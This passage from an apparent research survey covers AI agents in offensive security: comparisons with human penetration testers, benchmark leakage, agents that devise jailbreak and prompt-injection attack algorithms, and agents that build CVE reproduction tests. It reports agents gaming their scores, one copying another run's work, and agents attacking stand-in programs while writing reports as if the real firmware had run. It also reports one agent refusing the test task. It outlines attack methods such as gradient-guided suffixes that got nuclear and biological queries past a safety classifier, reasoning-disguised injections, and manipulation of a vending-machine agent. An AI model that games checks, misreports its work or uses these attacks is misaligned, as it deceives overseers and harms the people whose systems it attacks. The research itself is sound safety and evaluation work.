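The better version of ARTEMIS came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. The score combines each flaw's severity with the technical difficulty of finding and exploiting it. ARTEMIS would have come third if ranked only by number of valid reports. The professionals were more accurate, and 97% of their reports were confirmed, compared with 82% for the better version of ARTEMIS and 55% for the cheaper one. In one false report, ARTEMIS said it had logged in with a default password, but the server had sent it back to the login page.

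The cheaper version cost about $18 an hour in model fees and the better one $59, while Lin and colleagues put the cost of a professional at about $60 an hour. Over 10 hours, that comes to roughly $30 per valid report for the cheaper version, $66 for the better one and $87 for the average professional. These figures exclude the time of a researcher who watched the agents throughout, ready to stop them. Paying an observer $20 an hour would raise the cheaper version's cost to about $64 per valid report.

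Much of the difference between the agents came from their scaffolds. With the same GPT-5 model, ARTEMIS scored nearly three times as high as CyAgent on the live network. On Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag puzzles, the two were almost level, with ARTEMIS solving 48.6% and CyAgent 45.9%. Each ran only once on the network, so chance could account for some of the gap there, but testing only on puzzles would have missed it. Claude Code refused the task, although some of the same models did it when run in ARTEMIS.

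Agents and people missed different flaws. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious flaw in a Windows machine that they controlled through a graphical web page. ARTEMIS couldn't use the page properly, so it reported minor problems there and moved on. But it broke into an old server that the professionals had abandoned because their browsers wouldn't load its login page.

Ten hours is short for this kind of work, which usually takes one to two weeks. Lin and colleagues also had too few participants to test whether the differences were statistically significant.

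### Real products with unknown flaws

Irregular, a company that tests the cyber abilities of AI models, has built a benchmark from real software and hardware. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes targets that include phones, databases and hosted services with their normal defences in place. Irregular plants no flaws and doesn't tell the model where to look. It sets a goal for each challenge and checks whether the model achieves it.

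*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation Irregular carried out with OpenAI, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 of the 226 challenges and GPT-6 Astra solved 86. Between the two models, the success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved an elite challenge. Irregular doesn't give the budget per challenge, but says GPT-6 Astra's successful runs would be substantially cheaper than GPT-5.6 Sol's if both models had the same price per token.

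Some challenges can be solved by exploiting a known flaw in a realistic setup, so these results are not discovery rates. GPT-6 Astra discovered several zero-days during the tests, including one in a widely used database and another in a browser's JavaScript engine. Irregular had turned off the browser's sandbox, the barrier that normally contains such an attack, so a complete attack in normal use would have needed another flaw to escape it.

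The difficulty levels are Irregular's predictions, and they don't match the models' results. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard ones than on the medium ones. The elite level may therefore not be a ceiling. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra's abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets, but OpenAI reports that in expert-led assessments, the model used unknown flaws to run its own code in hardened browsers. Expert guidance or different targets could explain the discrepancy.

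### Hints and remembered answers

Even a short hint can remove the hardest part of the search. Lin and colleagues tested this with four flaws that professionals had found and ARTEMIS had missed. They reran the GPT-5 version with five levels of help, from detailed hints down to just the name of the machine. It found each flaw at least once, but found the database flaw only with the most detailed hint. They concluded that ARTEMIS had more trouble recognising the signs of a flaw than exploiting it. If other agents have the same weakness, CyberGym's descriptions help them with their weakest step, and even SEC-bench Pro's lists of files greatly narrow the search.

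Agents can also look up the answers. In earlier runs of SEC-bench Pro, when Codex had internet access, GPT-5.5 solved 122 of the 137 Linux tasks. Lee and colleagues found that agents had downloaded published fixes and, in one case, the original proof for the flaw they were supposed to find. GPT-5.5 solved 106 in the final offline runs, but Lee and colleagues had also tightened the grading by then, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of internet access alone.

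A model without internet access can still use what it learned in training. Wang and colleagues tested for this effect by comparing each model's results on flaws disclosed before and after its training data ended. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 11.9% of the older flaws and 12.5% of the newer ones. GPT-4.1's rate fell from 9.7% to 5.6%, but the difference was not statistically significant. The test included only 88 to 142 newer flaws per model, so it could have missed a moderate effect. It also provides little evidence about the high scores of 2026, because CyberGym's newest flaws date from April 2025 and later models may have trained on the fixes for all of them.

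More recent evidence comes from ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the original benchmark, but OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen the older flaws in training. On a new set of 20 flaws from June to August 2026, it scored 39%. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 78.5% to 5.5%, or 11.5% with looser limits on run length. The drops may reflect memorisation, but the new flaws may also be harder, and OpenAI says that some may be impossible to exploit under the test's rules. GPT-6 Astra still scored far higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on the new flaws, so memorisation of old flaws can't fully explain its improvement.

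Safeguards can lower scores. In November 2026, Vals AI, an independent testing company, gave GPT-6 Astra 41% on CyberBench, a test of finding and patching bugs. GLM 5.3 Flash, which cost only $0.28 per test, scored 68%. A likely explanation is that the public version of GPT-6 Astra refuses some security work, including building proofs of vulnerability. OpenAI ran its own exploit tests without production safeguards. A low score for a public model may therefore be a poor guide to what the same model can do for someone with fewer restrictions. Nie and colleagues reviewed 100 papers on security agents and found that results are often impossible to compare, partly because of differences like these.

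### From a test score to a faster programme

Controlled tests give good evidence that an agent can do a particular job at a particular cost, but much weaker evidence about how many flaws it would miss in real code. The AI Cyber Challenge teams missed 9 of the 63 planted flaws, or 14%, but nobody can calculate the same figure for real flaws, because the total is unknown. On the university network, the ten professionals found 49 different flaws between them, and most appeared in only one or two people's reports. This suggests that there were probably others that all ten missed.

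These tests also do not show how an agent would perform against an active defender. The university's IT staff knew about the penetration test and approved actions that they would normally have blocked. An agent can also get much better at finding and exploiting flaws without getting much better at avoiding detection. In Irregular's separate tests of individual skills, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% in vulnerability research and exploitation, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 52% in avoiding detection, up from 51%.

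The effect on a whole security programme is even harder to measure, because searching is only part of the work. Suppose a team spends 30% of its time searching and the rest preparing targets, checking reports and fixing flaws. If an agent makes the search ten times faster, the total time falls by 27%, so the team works about 1.4 times as fast overall. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a newer benchmark, covers more of the process because agents must find, prove and patch flaws. But none of these experiments measured the speed-up directly by comparing similar security teams working with and without agents.

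The experimenters also did much of the preparation themselves. Lee and colleagues rebuilt the old version of each program before the agent started, and DARPA's organisers left out five challenges that had no harness. Setting up an agent elsewhere can take considerable work. Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *OSS-CRS* that all seven systems from the AI Cyber Challenge final were largely unusable outside their original teams, because they depended on cloud infrastructure that no longer existed. After adapting the winning system to run elsewhere, they used it to find 10 previously unknown bugs in eight projects.

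## Experiments in which agents invent attacks on AI models

When OpenAI introduced a 2024 paper on automated attacks on AI models, it wrote that automated red-teamers often repeated known strategies or produced new ones that didn't work. By 2026, agents were producing attacks that beat every published method on some tests. The agents mostly combined and tuned the published methods, although a few of their ideas seem to have been new.

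### Why defences need fresh attacks

A defence's score depends heavily on which attacks it faces. Many defences for image classifiers looked strong against fixed attacks but failed against adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences whose designers had already tested them against adaptive attacks, as Ma, Li and colleagues recount in *AutoDojo* (2026).

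In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found the same weakness in defences for language models. They raised the attack success rate above 90% against many published defences, using the models' weights, full knowledge of each defence and a lot of computing power. Ma and colleagues say people often helped write these attacks, which makes the test hard to reproduce or run on every new defence.

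AutoDojo uses a language model to invent prompt injections. The model reviews how well earlier injections worked, suggests why some failed and writes a new one. The only feedback it then gets is how often the new injection succeeded. PIGuard, a filter that had blocked every fixed attack on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, failed to stop 28% of AutoDojo's attacks. Five defences had kept the success rate of fixed attacks on that agent close to zero, but only Progent, which limits the tools an agent may call, remained effective against AutoDojo. Tests that use fixed attacks therefore overstate how well many defences work.

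AutoDojo chooses from a list of known strategies, so it provides little evidence about whether a model could devise an attack from scratch. Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues had come closer to testing that in *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), in which agents tried to break 75 defences against adversarial examples, inputs altered to make a model err. According to *Claudini* (2026), the best agents succeeded on 21% of the real defences and 75% of the puzzle-style ones. Those agents had to break one given defence at a time, whereas agents in the *Claudini* experiments had the broader task of writing attack algorithms that work on many models.

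### Agents that rewrite attack algorithms

The attacks in *Claudini* add a short string of tokens to a request so that the model produces an output the attacker has chosen. An algorithm finds the string by trial and error, guided by the model's gradients, which show how small changes to the input would affect the output. The agent never writes the string itself. It writes the algorithm, and its aim is to reduce the loss

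$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \log p(t_i \mid \text{input},\, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

Here $t_1$ to $t_T$ are the tokens of the chosen output, and *p* is the probability the model assigns to each one given the input and the tokens before it. A loss of zero means the model assigns the chosen output a probability of 1.

The agent, usually Claude Opus 4.6, starts with the code and scores of more than 30 published methods. In each round, it reads earlier methods and results, writes a variant, submits it for a test with a fixed computing budget and reads the score. Each variant is added to the collection for later rounds. The researchers can step in if the agent gets stuck or starts gaming the score. At the end, they test the variants on targets the agent has never seen.

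One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that labels messages as safe or unsafe. The agent developed its methods on a single harmful query, and the researchers then tested them on 40 others about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The best published method got 19 of the 40 (48%) past the safeguard. Two independent runs of the agent produced methods that got 30 (75%) and 32 (80%) past it. An appendix lists only 40% for the first run's method, with no explanation for the difference.

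The researchers picked the winner of each run by its success on those same 40 queries. This somewhat inflates the agent's results, because they chose from about 100 variants per run, compared with 33 published methods. This advantage probably doesn't explain a gap of 11 to 13 queries.

In a harder test of generality, agents developed methods for making three small models output target sequences of ten random tokens. The researchers then used these methods for prompt injection against Meta-SecAlign-70B, an unrelated model hardened against such attacks. The best agent-made methods succeeded on all 50 test instructions, while the best published method succeeded on 82% after automatic tuning.

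However, only the algorithms transferred, and they still had to compute each attack string from the hardened model's own weights. To count as a success, an attack only had to make the model print one harmless word. The researchers also fed in tokens directly, so some of the strings might fail if typed as text.

### Better than automatic tuning, on some models

To check whether the published methods were just badly tuned, the researchers ran Optuna, a standard tool for finding good parameter settings, on the 25 best methods with 100 trials each. Claude's sixth variant beat the best of those 2,500 trials, and Claude eventually reached a loss about a tenth as large as that trial's. Optuna's later settings lowered the loss on the training targets but not on new ones, whereas Claude's improvements carried over to new targets.

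The tenfold advantage comes from Qwen-2.5-7B, the model on which Optuna did all its tuning. Losses on unseen targets show a more mixed picture across five models:

| Model | Best published method, tuned or not | Better of the two leading Claude-made methods |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.24 | 0.27 |
| Llama-3-8B | 2.01 | 0.40 |
| Gemma-7B | 2.44 | 2.33 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| Llama-2-7B | 3.05 | 4.17 |

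This comparison favours the published methods, because it uses the best of dozens of them for each model separately. Averaged over all five models, the two Claude-made methods each had a loss of 1.85, compared with 2.51 for the best single published method. But on Llama-2-7B, one of the models Claude had used for development, a tuned version of a 2023 attack called GCG did better than either.

### How much was new

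The agents did much better with the full library of earlier methods. Claude Opus 4.6 reached a loss of 0.12 on its training targets with it, but its best loss was 2.12 when it started with only GCG. At those losses, the model under attack gave each target token a typical probability of about 89% and 12%, respectively. Even the weaker result drew on earlier work, because the agent found another published method on the internet. GPT-5.5's best loss rose from 1.06 to 6.03 without the library.

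Most of the progress came from merging parts of published algorithms and then adjusting their settings. New ideas were rare, and most were ways of restarting a search that had got stuck. *Claudini* reports no fundamentally new algorithm. It suggests that the set-up may be partly to blame, since the agent had to run a whole attack to test any idea, whereas a human researcher would try out half-formed ones. It therefore treats the results as a lower bound on what agents can do, which is plausible but untested.

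Agents from different companies can also come up with the same method. Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.6 independently combined the same two published methods and adjusted the same three settings. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind report a similar result in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They searched for better detectors of harmful requests using AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the best-scoring programs, and it found much the same detector design as the one they had designed themselves.

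On the other hand, the two Claude runs against the safeguard ended with very different algorithms. Whether two runs use the same model therefore doesn't determine whether they make the same discovery. There are too few runs to say how often duplication happens with the same model or with different ones, but a shared library of starting methods probably makes it more likely.

Recombination can still be very fast. GPT-5.5's experiments averaged about 19 minutes each, so 100 would take roughly 32 hours. People had published the methods in the library over about seven years. But if agents mainly recombine, their gains should shrink as they use up the good combinations, until someone adds a new idea to the library.

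### Searching without the model's weights

Outsiders can't read the weights of most commercial models. In *AUTORISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026), an agent works only through ordinary requests. The agent edits a program that generates jailbreak prompts, and a fixed test harness runs the program against the target models. Three language models from different companies judge the targets' answers, and a jailbreak counts as successful if at least two rate the answer harmful. The agent keeps its change if the overall score rises and undoes it otherwise.

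Gautam and colleagues tested whether freedom to rewrite the program helped by running three versions of the agent against GPT-4.1 for 30 rounds each. The version that could change only numerical settings averaged a 46% attack success rate over the last 13 rounds. The version that could also add written descriptions of techniques averaged 64%, and the one that could rewrite anything averaged 79%. The last two versions had similar best rounds, at 83% and 85%, so the main benefit of full freedom was that success stayed high. Each version appears to have run only once, so chance may account for some of the difference.

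The unrestricted agent added eight new ways of building prompts, each again a combination of two or more of the techniques it had started with. The agent's score included a reward for novelty, but this depended only on whether prompts differed from those of the previous three rounds, so a technique that researchers had known for years could earn the full reward.

After developing attacks on four mid-range models, the agent produced a set of 200 prompts. On five models it had not used for development, these prompts succeeded 40% of the time, compared with 23% for the best existing set. Much of that lead came from GPT-4.1-mini, which is closely related to one of the development models. Without it, the averages are 28% and 19.5%. Against GPT-5.2, the strongest of the five, the agent's prompts succeeded only 3% of the time.

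In a separate run, the agent attacked two better-defended models, GPT-5.4 and o4-mini. The starting techniques worked only 1% to 2% of the time, and 97% of the successes came from two others. One disguises requests with a cipher, and the other, many-shot jailbreaking, fills the input with examples. Gautam and colleagues call these inventions, but Kramár and colleagues cite earlier work on both kinds of attack, including a 2024 paper on the many-shot kind. The agent's instructions also listed known techniques and gave hints about frontier models. The agent more likely worked out which known technique suited each target, which is useful to an attacker but a smaller achievement than inventing the techniques.

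The search was cheap, at about 7 cents per successful jailbreak in the run against mid-range models (579 for $41) and about 29 cents in the run against stronger ones (258 for $75). More than half the money went on judging the answers. Reliable jailbreaks cost more than these averages, because when the researchers replayed the prompts, only about 29% worked again on GPT-5.4 and 43% on o4-mini.

### Comparisons with human red-teamers

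The most direct comparison with people comes from OpenAI. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained a model to attack other models, mainly by prompt injection. GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5 and was trained against a varied group of defending models that were learning to resist it at the same time. The training used about as much computing power as OpenAI's reinforcement learning for a recent GPT-5 model, far more than it takes to give instructions to an existing agent.

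The test used scenarios from a public competition on indirect prompt injection, with GPT-5.1 as the target. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and human red-teamers in 13%. Practice against the target seems to explain part of this gap. Ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human red-teamers when it had to write an attack without testing it, and much better when it could test drafts on the target first.

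The competition's scenarios and goals were also fixed in advance, so it measured skill at a set task. Wallace and colleagues note that people may find scenarios or whole classes of attack that GPT-Red would not.

GPT-Red also provides the best evidence in these experiments that an AI attacker can find a new technique. Early in training, it wrote crude commands to ignore previous instructions. Later it learned to disguise planted text as the target's own earlier reasoning, which fooled a wide range of models. Wallace and colleagues say the technique was new when GPT-Red found it. But Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell discovered it independently at around the same time, so human researchers were at most slightly behind.

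The variety of attacks depended on how the researchers set up the training. In early experiments with a single defender, attackers often settled on one narrow kind of attack. Training against many defenders with different weaknesses rewarded attackers for studying each target, and an attack that worked on one defender often failed on another.

GPT-Red also succeeded outside the laboratory. After practising in a simulation, it attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new product and offer it at the same price, and cancel another customer's order.

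A technique found this way may not stay useful for long. After OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, GPT-Red's success rate in the competition scenarios fell below 4%. On a test of attacks disguised as reasoning, GPT-5.1 had resisted 5.2% and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. These figures are encouraging for defenders, but GPT-5.6 was tested against the same attacker it had learned from. GPT-5.6 also resisted all the human attacks from the competition, but those were fixed and written before the model existed, and such results tend to overstate a defence. An attacker trained separately would be a better test.

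### What the search needs

The methods in *Claudini* need gradients, and therefore a model's weights. Anyone can run them against an open-weight model, but only the developer, or someone the developer trusts, can run them against a closed one. Developers should therefore be able to test their own closed models more thoroughly than outsiders can. *Claudini* also proposes automated attack search as a minimum requirement for evaluating any defence.

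Useful feedback also matters, but the evidence conflicts on how much it helps an attacker. Kramár and colleagues wanted difficult prompts to test the detectors that flag when users ask Gemini, Google's AI model, for help with cyberattacks. They used AlphaEvolve to improve the instructions given to an attacking model, which raised its success rate on a single try from 20% to 26%. Letting the attacker learn from its failures over ten turns worked no better than repeating the first turn ten times.

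Repetition is a strong baseline. If each independent attempt has a 20% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten is

$$1 - (1 - 0.2)^{10} \approx 89\%$$

An adaptive attacker has to beat that figure to show that it is learning anything useful. Wallace and colleagues' attacker did, because refining one attack step by step worked better than making the same number of independent attempts. One possible reason is that their attacker could see the target's full response and the probabilities behind it, while the attacker in the Gemini tests learned only whether it had got past the detector and whether the model had complied. The models and tasks also differed, so this explanation is uncertain.

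An automatic score makes thousands of attempts practical, but an agent may learn to exploit the score. In early runs at Google DeepMind, AlphaEvolve sometimes produced prompts so long that they crashed the servers, because the scoring program counted a missing answer as a success. In one of the Claudini runs against the safeguard, Claude stopped finding real improvements and began searching for lucky random starting points and reusing earlier answers. About 90 of that run's 189 variants exploited the score in these ways, which greatly reduced the loss on the training query but didn't help on new queries. GPT-5.5 took eight attempts to find a shortcut that lowered the loss without producing a better attack algorithm.

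A poor judge causes a similar problem. The first scoring rules in AutoRISE often treated a model's willingness to discuss a harmful topic as help with it. When checked against human labels on three datasets, only about 67% of the jailbreaks the judge reported were real. After Gautam and colleagues rewrote the rules, the figure rose to 91%. An agent working with the earlier judge could have spent much of its time improving attacks that didn't work.

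People still had to find and fix these problems. The Claudini researchers told GPT-5.5 not to use its shortcut, and they stopped and rewound another run after its agent began copying from a Claude run on the same machines. Kramár and colleagues describe a cycle of short trial runs, checks on measures that AlphaEvolve wasn't optimising, and repairs to the test before each longer run. They say building a suitable test took a lot of work. The hours and dollars reported for these searches mostly exclude this work.

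## Experiments in generating security test cases

Starting from a public notice about a fixed vulnerability can reduce the work of building a security test, because someone has already found, described and repaired the flaw. Since 2025, several groups have used agents to turn these notices into runnable tests. This works fairly well for open-source libraries and very badly for device firmware, and some of the results look like tests but never interact with the vulnerable software.

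In an older form of the idea, a language model reads a library's code and writes the harness that a fuzzer needs to test it. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the security tasks that language models could already do. The harness provides a prepared target, and the fuzzer's bug oracle provides an automatic check. A harness is useful for discovery but poor for measurement because it comes with no known flaw to find, whereas a test built from a vulnerability notice has at least one.

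### From a notice to a runnable test

Suppose the maintainer of the image library in the earlier example has added the missing width check and published a CVE record. An agent first gathers the record, the maintainer's advisory and the code change that fixed the flaw. It rebuilds the last version before the fix and sets up whatever that version needs to run. Next it makes the proof of vulnerability, an image file that triggers the bad write. Finally, it writes a check that passes when the file triggers the flaw in the old version and fails when the file does no harm to the repaired one.

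CVE records often omit information the agent needs. Lotfi, Katsis and Bertino (2025), in *Automated Vulnerability Validation and Verification*, found significant inconsistencies in the descriptions they used. Ullah and colleagues tested the effect of missing information using 15 flaws that their system, CVE-GENIE, could reliably reproduce from complete records. It reproduced 11 of them without the advisory, 10 without the fix and 9 from the description alone. The fix helps because it shows the agent where in the code to look. These 15 flaws were easier cases, so missing information may reduce success more on harder ones.

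Rebuilding the affected version is simple when a package manager still offers it, because the agent can request it by version number, but agents in CVE-GENIE's trials sometimes installed the latest version, which no longer had the flaw. Current agents cannot run alongside some older software, so *CyberGym-E2E*, the benchmark in which agents find, prove and patch flaws, had to move some flaws from operating systems of about 2016 to newer ones and confirm that the proofs still worked.

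More attempts fail at setting up the environment than at any other step. In a trial by Ullah and colleagues on 60 records, the best model set up 32 of the programs, so nearly half of the records failed before any security work began. From those 32, CVE-GENIE produced 16 valid proofs and 15 accurate checks. Web applications are especially hard to set up because they may need a database, user accounts and existing data. In *One Pipeline Does Not Fit All*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) traced 52 of their system's 88 failures to environment setup.

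A proof can also run without triggering the flaw it targets. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction*, gave agents the exact location of each flaw and asked only for a proof. The best agent's proofs ran without errors for 70% of the flaws but triggered only about a fifth of them. Logging in was a common obstacle, partly because the researchers didn't let the agents use a browser. Of 12 SQL injection flaws, the same agent triggered eight when the researchers supplied a login token, six when they told it to log in by itself and one when they gave it no login information.

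The check for an exploit can be wrong even when the exploit works. CVE-GENIE's first check for a flaw in sqlparse, a library that reads database queries, looked only for the name of the expected error in the program's output. Any program that printed the name would have passed. After a reviewing agent objected, CVE-GENIE wrote a check that also confirmed the library's version and that the error came from the library's code.

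### How often the whole process works

Five studies measured how often agents complete every step. *ReproBench* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) set the hardest test. It gave agents only a CVE number and asked them to reproduce flaws in the firmware of routers, cameras and similar devices.

| Study | Flaws tried | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-GENIE, by Ullah and colleagues | 841 in open-source software | 428 (51%) |
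| Lotfi and colleagues | 102 in open-source software | 71 (70%) |
| Liu and colleagues | 80 in web software | 18 (22.5%) by the best agent, within three tries |
| TAILOR, by He, Zhang and colleagues | 200, mostly in web software | 112 (56%) |
| ReproBench, by He, Wu and colleagues | 30 in firmware, each tried by five models | 8 of 150 flaw–model pairs (5.3%) |

These rates depend as much on the samples as on the agents. Lotfi and colleagues chose their records by hand and left out some flaws that needed physical hardware. People also stepped in on some cases after the system had used up its tries. Ullah and colleagues took every record from a 12-month period that met their conditions, mainly that the source code was public, so their 51% is a better guide to what an evaluator could expect from new records. Liu and colleagues' agents reproduced 63% of the flaws in one class of JavaScript library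 flaw, but none of the SQL injection flaws.

TAILOR was designed for web flaws that depend on what has already happened in the application. To show that one customer can read another's invoices, for example, an agent first needs two accounts and an invoice. TAILOR creates these before the attack begins, so the attacking agent doesn't also have to set them up. It reproduced 34 of 79 flaws that CVE-GENIE had failed to reproduce. Tests with parts of TAILOR removed suggest that the design helped, but TAILOR also used a newer model and had a higher spending limit, so the design probably doesn't explain the whole improvement.

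GLM-5.2 accounted for five of the eight successes on ReproBench, mainly because it kept looking for the firmware and tried alternatives when something failed. In 14 of the 15 runs on one Xiaomi router, agents assumed that the firmware was unavailable. In the remaining run, the agent found it on the manufacturer's download server. Even with the right firmware, agents usually failed to get the device's software running on an ordinary computer, which lacked the hardware and stored settings the software needed.

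### What a generated test costs

Ullah and colleagues report that CVE-GENIE cost an average of $2.77 per CVE. If that average includes failures, each successful reproduction cost about $5.44. Each success by Liu and colleagues' agents cost between $1.68 and $2.19 and took about half an hour, but these figures leave out failed attempts. Their best agent succeeded on 10% of single attempts, so if a failure costs as much as a success, each reproduced flaw cost about $22 with failures included. TAILOR's spending limits were $10 for a web flaw and $6 for any other.

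The best available figure for how long experts take to reproduce a vulnerability comes from Mu and colleagues, cited by Ullah and colleagues. Their 43 experts spent more than 3,600 hours reproducing 368 memory flaws in Linux, or about 9.8 hours per flaw. At the $60 an hour that Lin and colleagues used for a professional penetration tester, each flaw would cost about $590 to reproduce, more than 100 times CVE-GENIE's $5.44.

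An expert should still check the generated test, though. If this takes half an hour to two hours, as Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro assumed for bug reports, the total cost is $35 to $125, which makes the generated test about 5 to 17 times cheaper. The saving on equivalent tests is probably smaller, because memory flaws in Linux are hard to reproduce and only 3% of CVE-GENIE's sample were memory flaws of any kind.

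### Starting from flaws that already have a proof

*CyberGym-E2E* avoids the hardest steps by using flaws found by Google's OSS-Fuzz, each of which comes with an input that triggers it. OSS-Fuzz had found more than 13,000 vulnerabilities by May 2025, so the pipeline has many to draw on. It searches a project's history for the change that stopped the input from triggering the flaw, builds the versions just before and after that change, and confirms that the input crashes only the earlier one. An agent then finds the tests that the project's developers wrote and gets them running, so that the benchmark can catch patches that break the program. Finally, experts review the tests and their results.

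The pipeline discards most of its candidates. The first step removed about half, because the developers' note on the fix was uninformative or covered unrelated problems, and left about 1,400. Confirming the two versions reduced this to about 1,200, and getting the developers' tests to run reduced it to about 800. Experts rejected 26% of the rest, leaving 615 tasks, a little over a fifth of the original candidates. The benchmark has since grown to 920 tasks, drawn from 139 projects. The slowest step is still the human review of whether the developers' tests cover the repaired code.

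In the full task, the agent gets the code but no description of the flaw. It has to find a flaw, prove it and patch it within 90 minutes and, in most runs, $10. In an easier version, it gets the proof and only has to write the patch. The results on all 920 tasks were:

| Model | Patch only | Find, prove and patch any flaw | Find, prove and patch the original flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1% | 65.9% | 22.2% |
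| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0% | 43.8% | 20.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.1% | 37.9% | 15.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no spending limit | 85.8% | 62.6% | 26.2% |

Finding and proving the flaw was much harder than patching it, and Opus 4.6's score depended heavily on the budget. About two-thirds of GPT-5.4's successes involved a different flaw from the one the task was built around. *CyberGym-E2E* reasonably counts these as successes, since the agent did find and fix a real flaw. But a task's difficulty then depends on how many other flaws the old version contains, which the benchmark's builders don't know.

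The scores also rose quickly. On the first 615 tasks, the best of the previous generation of models scored 22.6% with the $10 limit. Without a spending limit, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 34.1%, compared with 62.6% for Opus 4.6 on the larger set. The two sets differ, but the additional tasks came from the same pipeline and clearly did not keep the benchmark hard.

### Fakes, wrong checks and duplicates

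When a setup is difficult, agents often fake it. In 204 of ReproBench's 450 runs, the agent wrote a small stand-in program with the same kind of flaw and attacked that instead. The reports were often coherent, with valid crashes and correct attack code, but the real firmware had never run. An evaluator who read only the final reports could have mistaken nearly half the runs for tests of the real devices. He, Wu and colleagues caught the substitutions by giving no credit for the last two steps unless there was evidence from the run that the real program had been running.

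CVE-GENIE had a similar problem and relies on its reviewing agents to catch it. When Ullah and colleagues removed these agents, correct reproductions fell from 15 out of 15 to 8. They also report a 47% rise in false reproductions, which suggests that the other seven were wrongly counted as successes. The reviewing agents also reject some valid reproductions. This is the better error for a test builder, because losing a valid test costs a few dollars, whereas keeping a false one distorts every later score.

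TAILOR also replays the attack and, where it can, compares it with normal behaviour. If an attack appears to let one user change another's data, TAILOR looks for evidence that the application normally refuses such requests, because the application might be designed to allow them.

Running the proof on both the flawed and the repaired version is a stronger safeguard, because a stand-in or a spoofed error message would usually behave the same way on both. However, this test can be too strict, as the results on SEC-bench Pro showed, and it needs a clear signal of success. *CyberGym-E2E* uses crashes as that signal, so it covers only memory flaws in C and C++ programs. Its checks also accept a small number of shallow patches, which block the crash where it appears without fixing the underlying mistake.

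Tests that people build have faulty checks too. *CyberEvolver* (2026) reports that CVE-Bench, a set of 40 serious web vulnerabilities, needed two rounds of corrections after an audit found problems with how it judged success. Being able to upload any file had counted as a successful attack, but one correction required being able to run commands on the server instead. OpenAI's published results for GPT-5.3-Codex still used the original version. Faulty checks can therefore stay in use after someone has fixed them, and a pipeline that produces hundreds of tests a year will add more to track.

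A collection of test cases looks larger than it is when many of its flaws are in the same program. At least 15 of Lotfi and colleagues' 71 reproduced flaws were in one machine-learning library, TensorFlow, and 35 of CVE-GENIE's 428 were in a single product, lunary. An agent that learns to set up one of these programs has done much of the work for all the flaws in it. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) sought a fresh alternative to CVE-Bench and therefore excluded every application that CVE-Bench had used, as well as every flaw.

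### Difficulty, leakage and circularity

Every test in these studies comes from a flaw that someone has already found, and usually from one that an agent could reproduce. The flaws that are hardest to set up or trigger are left out, so the finished test set is easier than the full set of recorded flaws. This matters most for an evaluator who wants to know whether a new model can do something earlier models couldn't.

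*CyberFactory* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) turns public flaws into tasks with a two-sided check, then removes CVE-based tasks that existing models can solve directly. This makes the remaining set harder but introduces a bias. If evaluators discard everything that one model can solve, that model will do badly on what is left, while an equally good model with different strengths may do much better. Filtering with several models would reduce this bias.

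Leakage is hard to avoid because the notice, the fix and often the proof are public from the start. So far, there is little sign that leakage has inflated scores much. On CyberGym-E2E, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 19.4% of tasks disclosed before its training data ended and 18.8% of later ones. GPT-5.2-Codex's success rate fell from 21.7% to 13.0%, a drop that was not statistically significant but could still be real. TAILOR reproduced a larger share of flaws from 2025 and 2026 than of older ones, the opposite of what would be expected from memorisation, although the mix of flaws may have differed between years.

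Publishing generated tests makes the problem worse because later models may train on them. Ullah and colleagues, for example, released their proofs, checks and complete agent logs for other researchers to use. An evaluator with a working pipeline can instead keep the tests private and build new ones from public notices that appeared after a model's training ended. The model could not have seen those flaws in training, though it could look them up if the test allowed internet access.

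Yang and colleagues also used the tasks from this pipeline to generate worked examples, then trained an open-weight model, Qwen 3.5, on the successful ones. Its score on the original CyberGym rose from 29.6% to 58.1%. Both the training tasks and CyberGym draw on OSS-Fuzz flaws, so any overlap between them would inflate the gain. Even without overlap, practice on many tasks of the same form should help a model with the next batch. Making tests easier to generate could therefore shorten the time they remain useful.

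Circularity is a greater risk when the same model family generates the tests and is evaluated on them. CVE-GENIE saves a test only after its agents, which run on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, have produced a working proof. Those models have therefore already solved every test, though they had the fix and the advisory, which a model being evaluated might not get. There is no guarantee that another company's model could solve them all. If the same family also reviews the checks, it may miss the kinds of mistakes it tends to make.

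CyberGym-E2E is less exposed to this because its proofs come from a fuzzer, so a flaw can enter the benchmark even if no agent can trigger it. Agents still influence the selection, since a project drops out if they can't get its developers' tests running. None of these studies measured how much a model gains on tests that its own family wrote. An evaluator could measure this by having two model families each build a test set from the same records, then giving both sets to both families.

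### Which tests can be renewed cheaply

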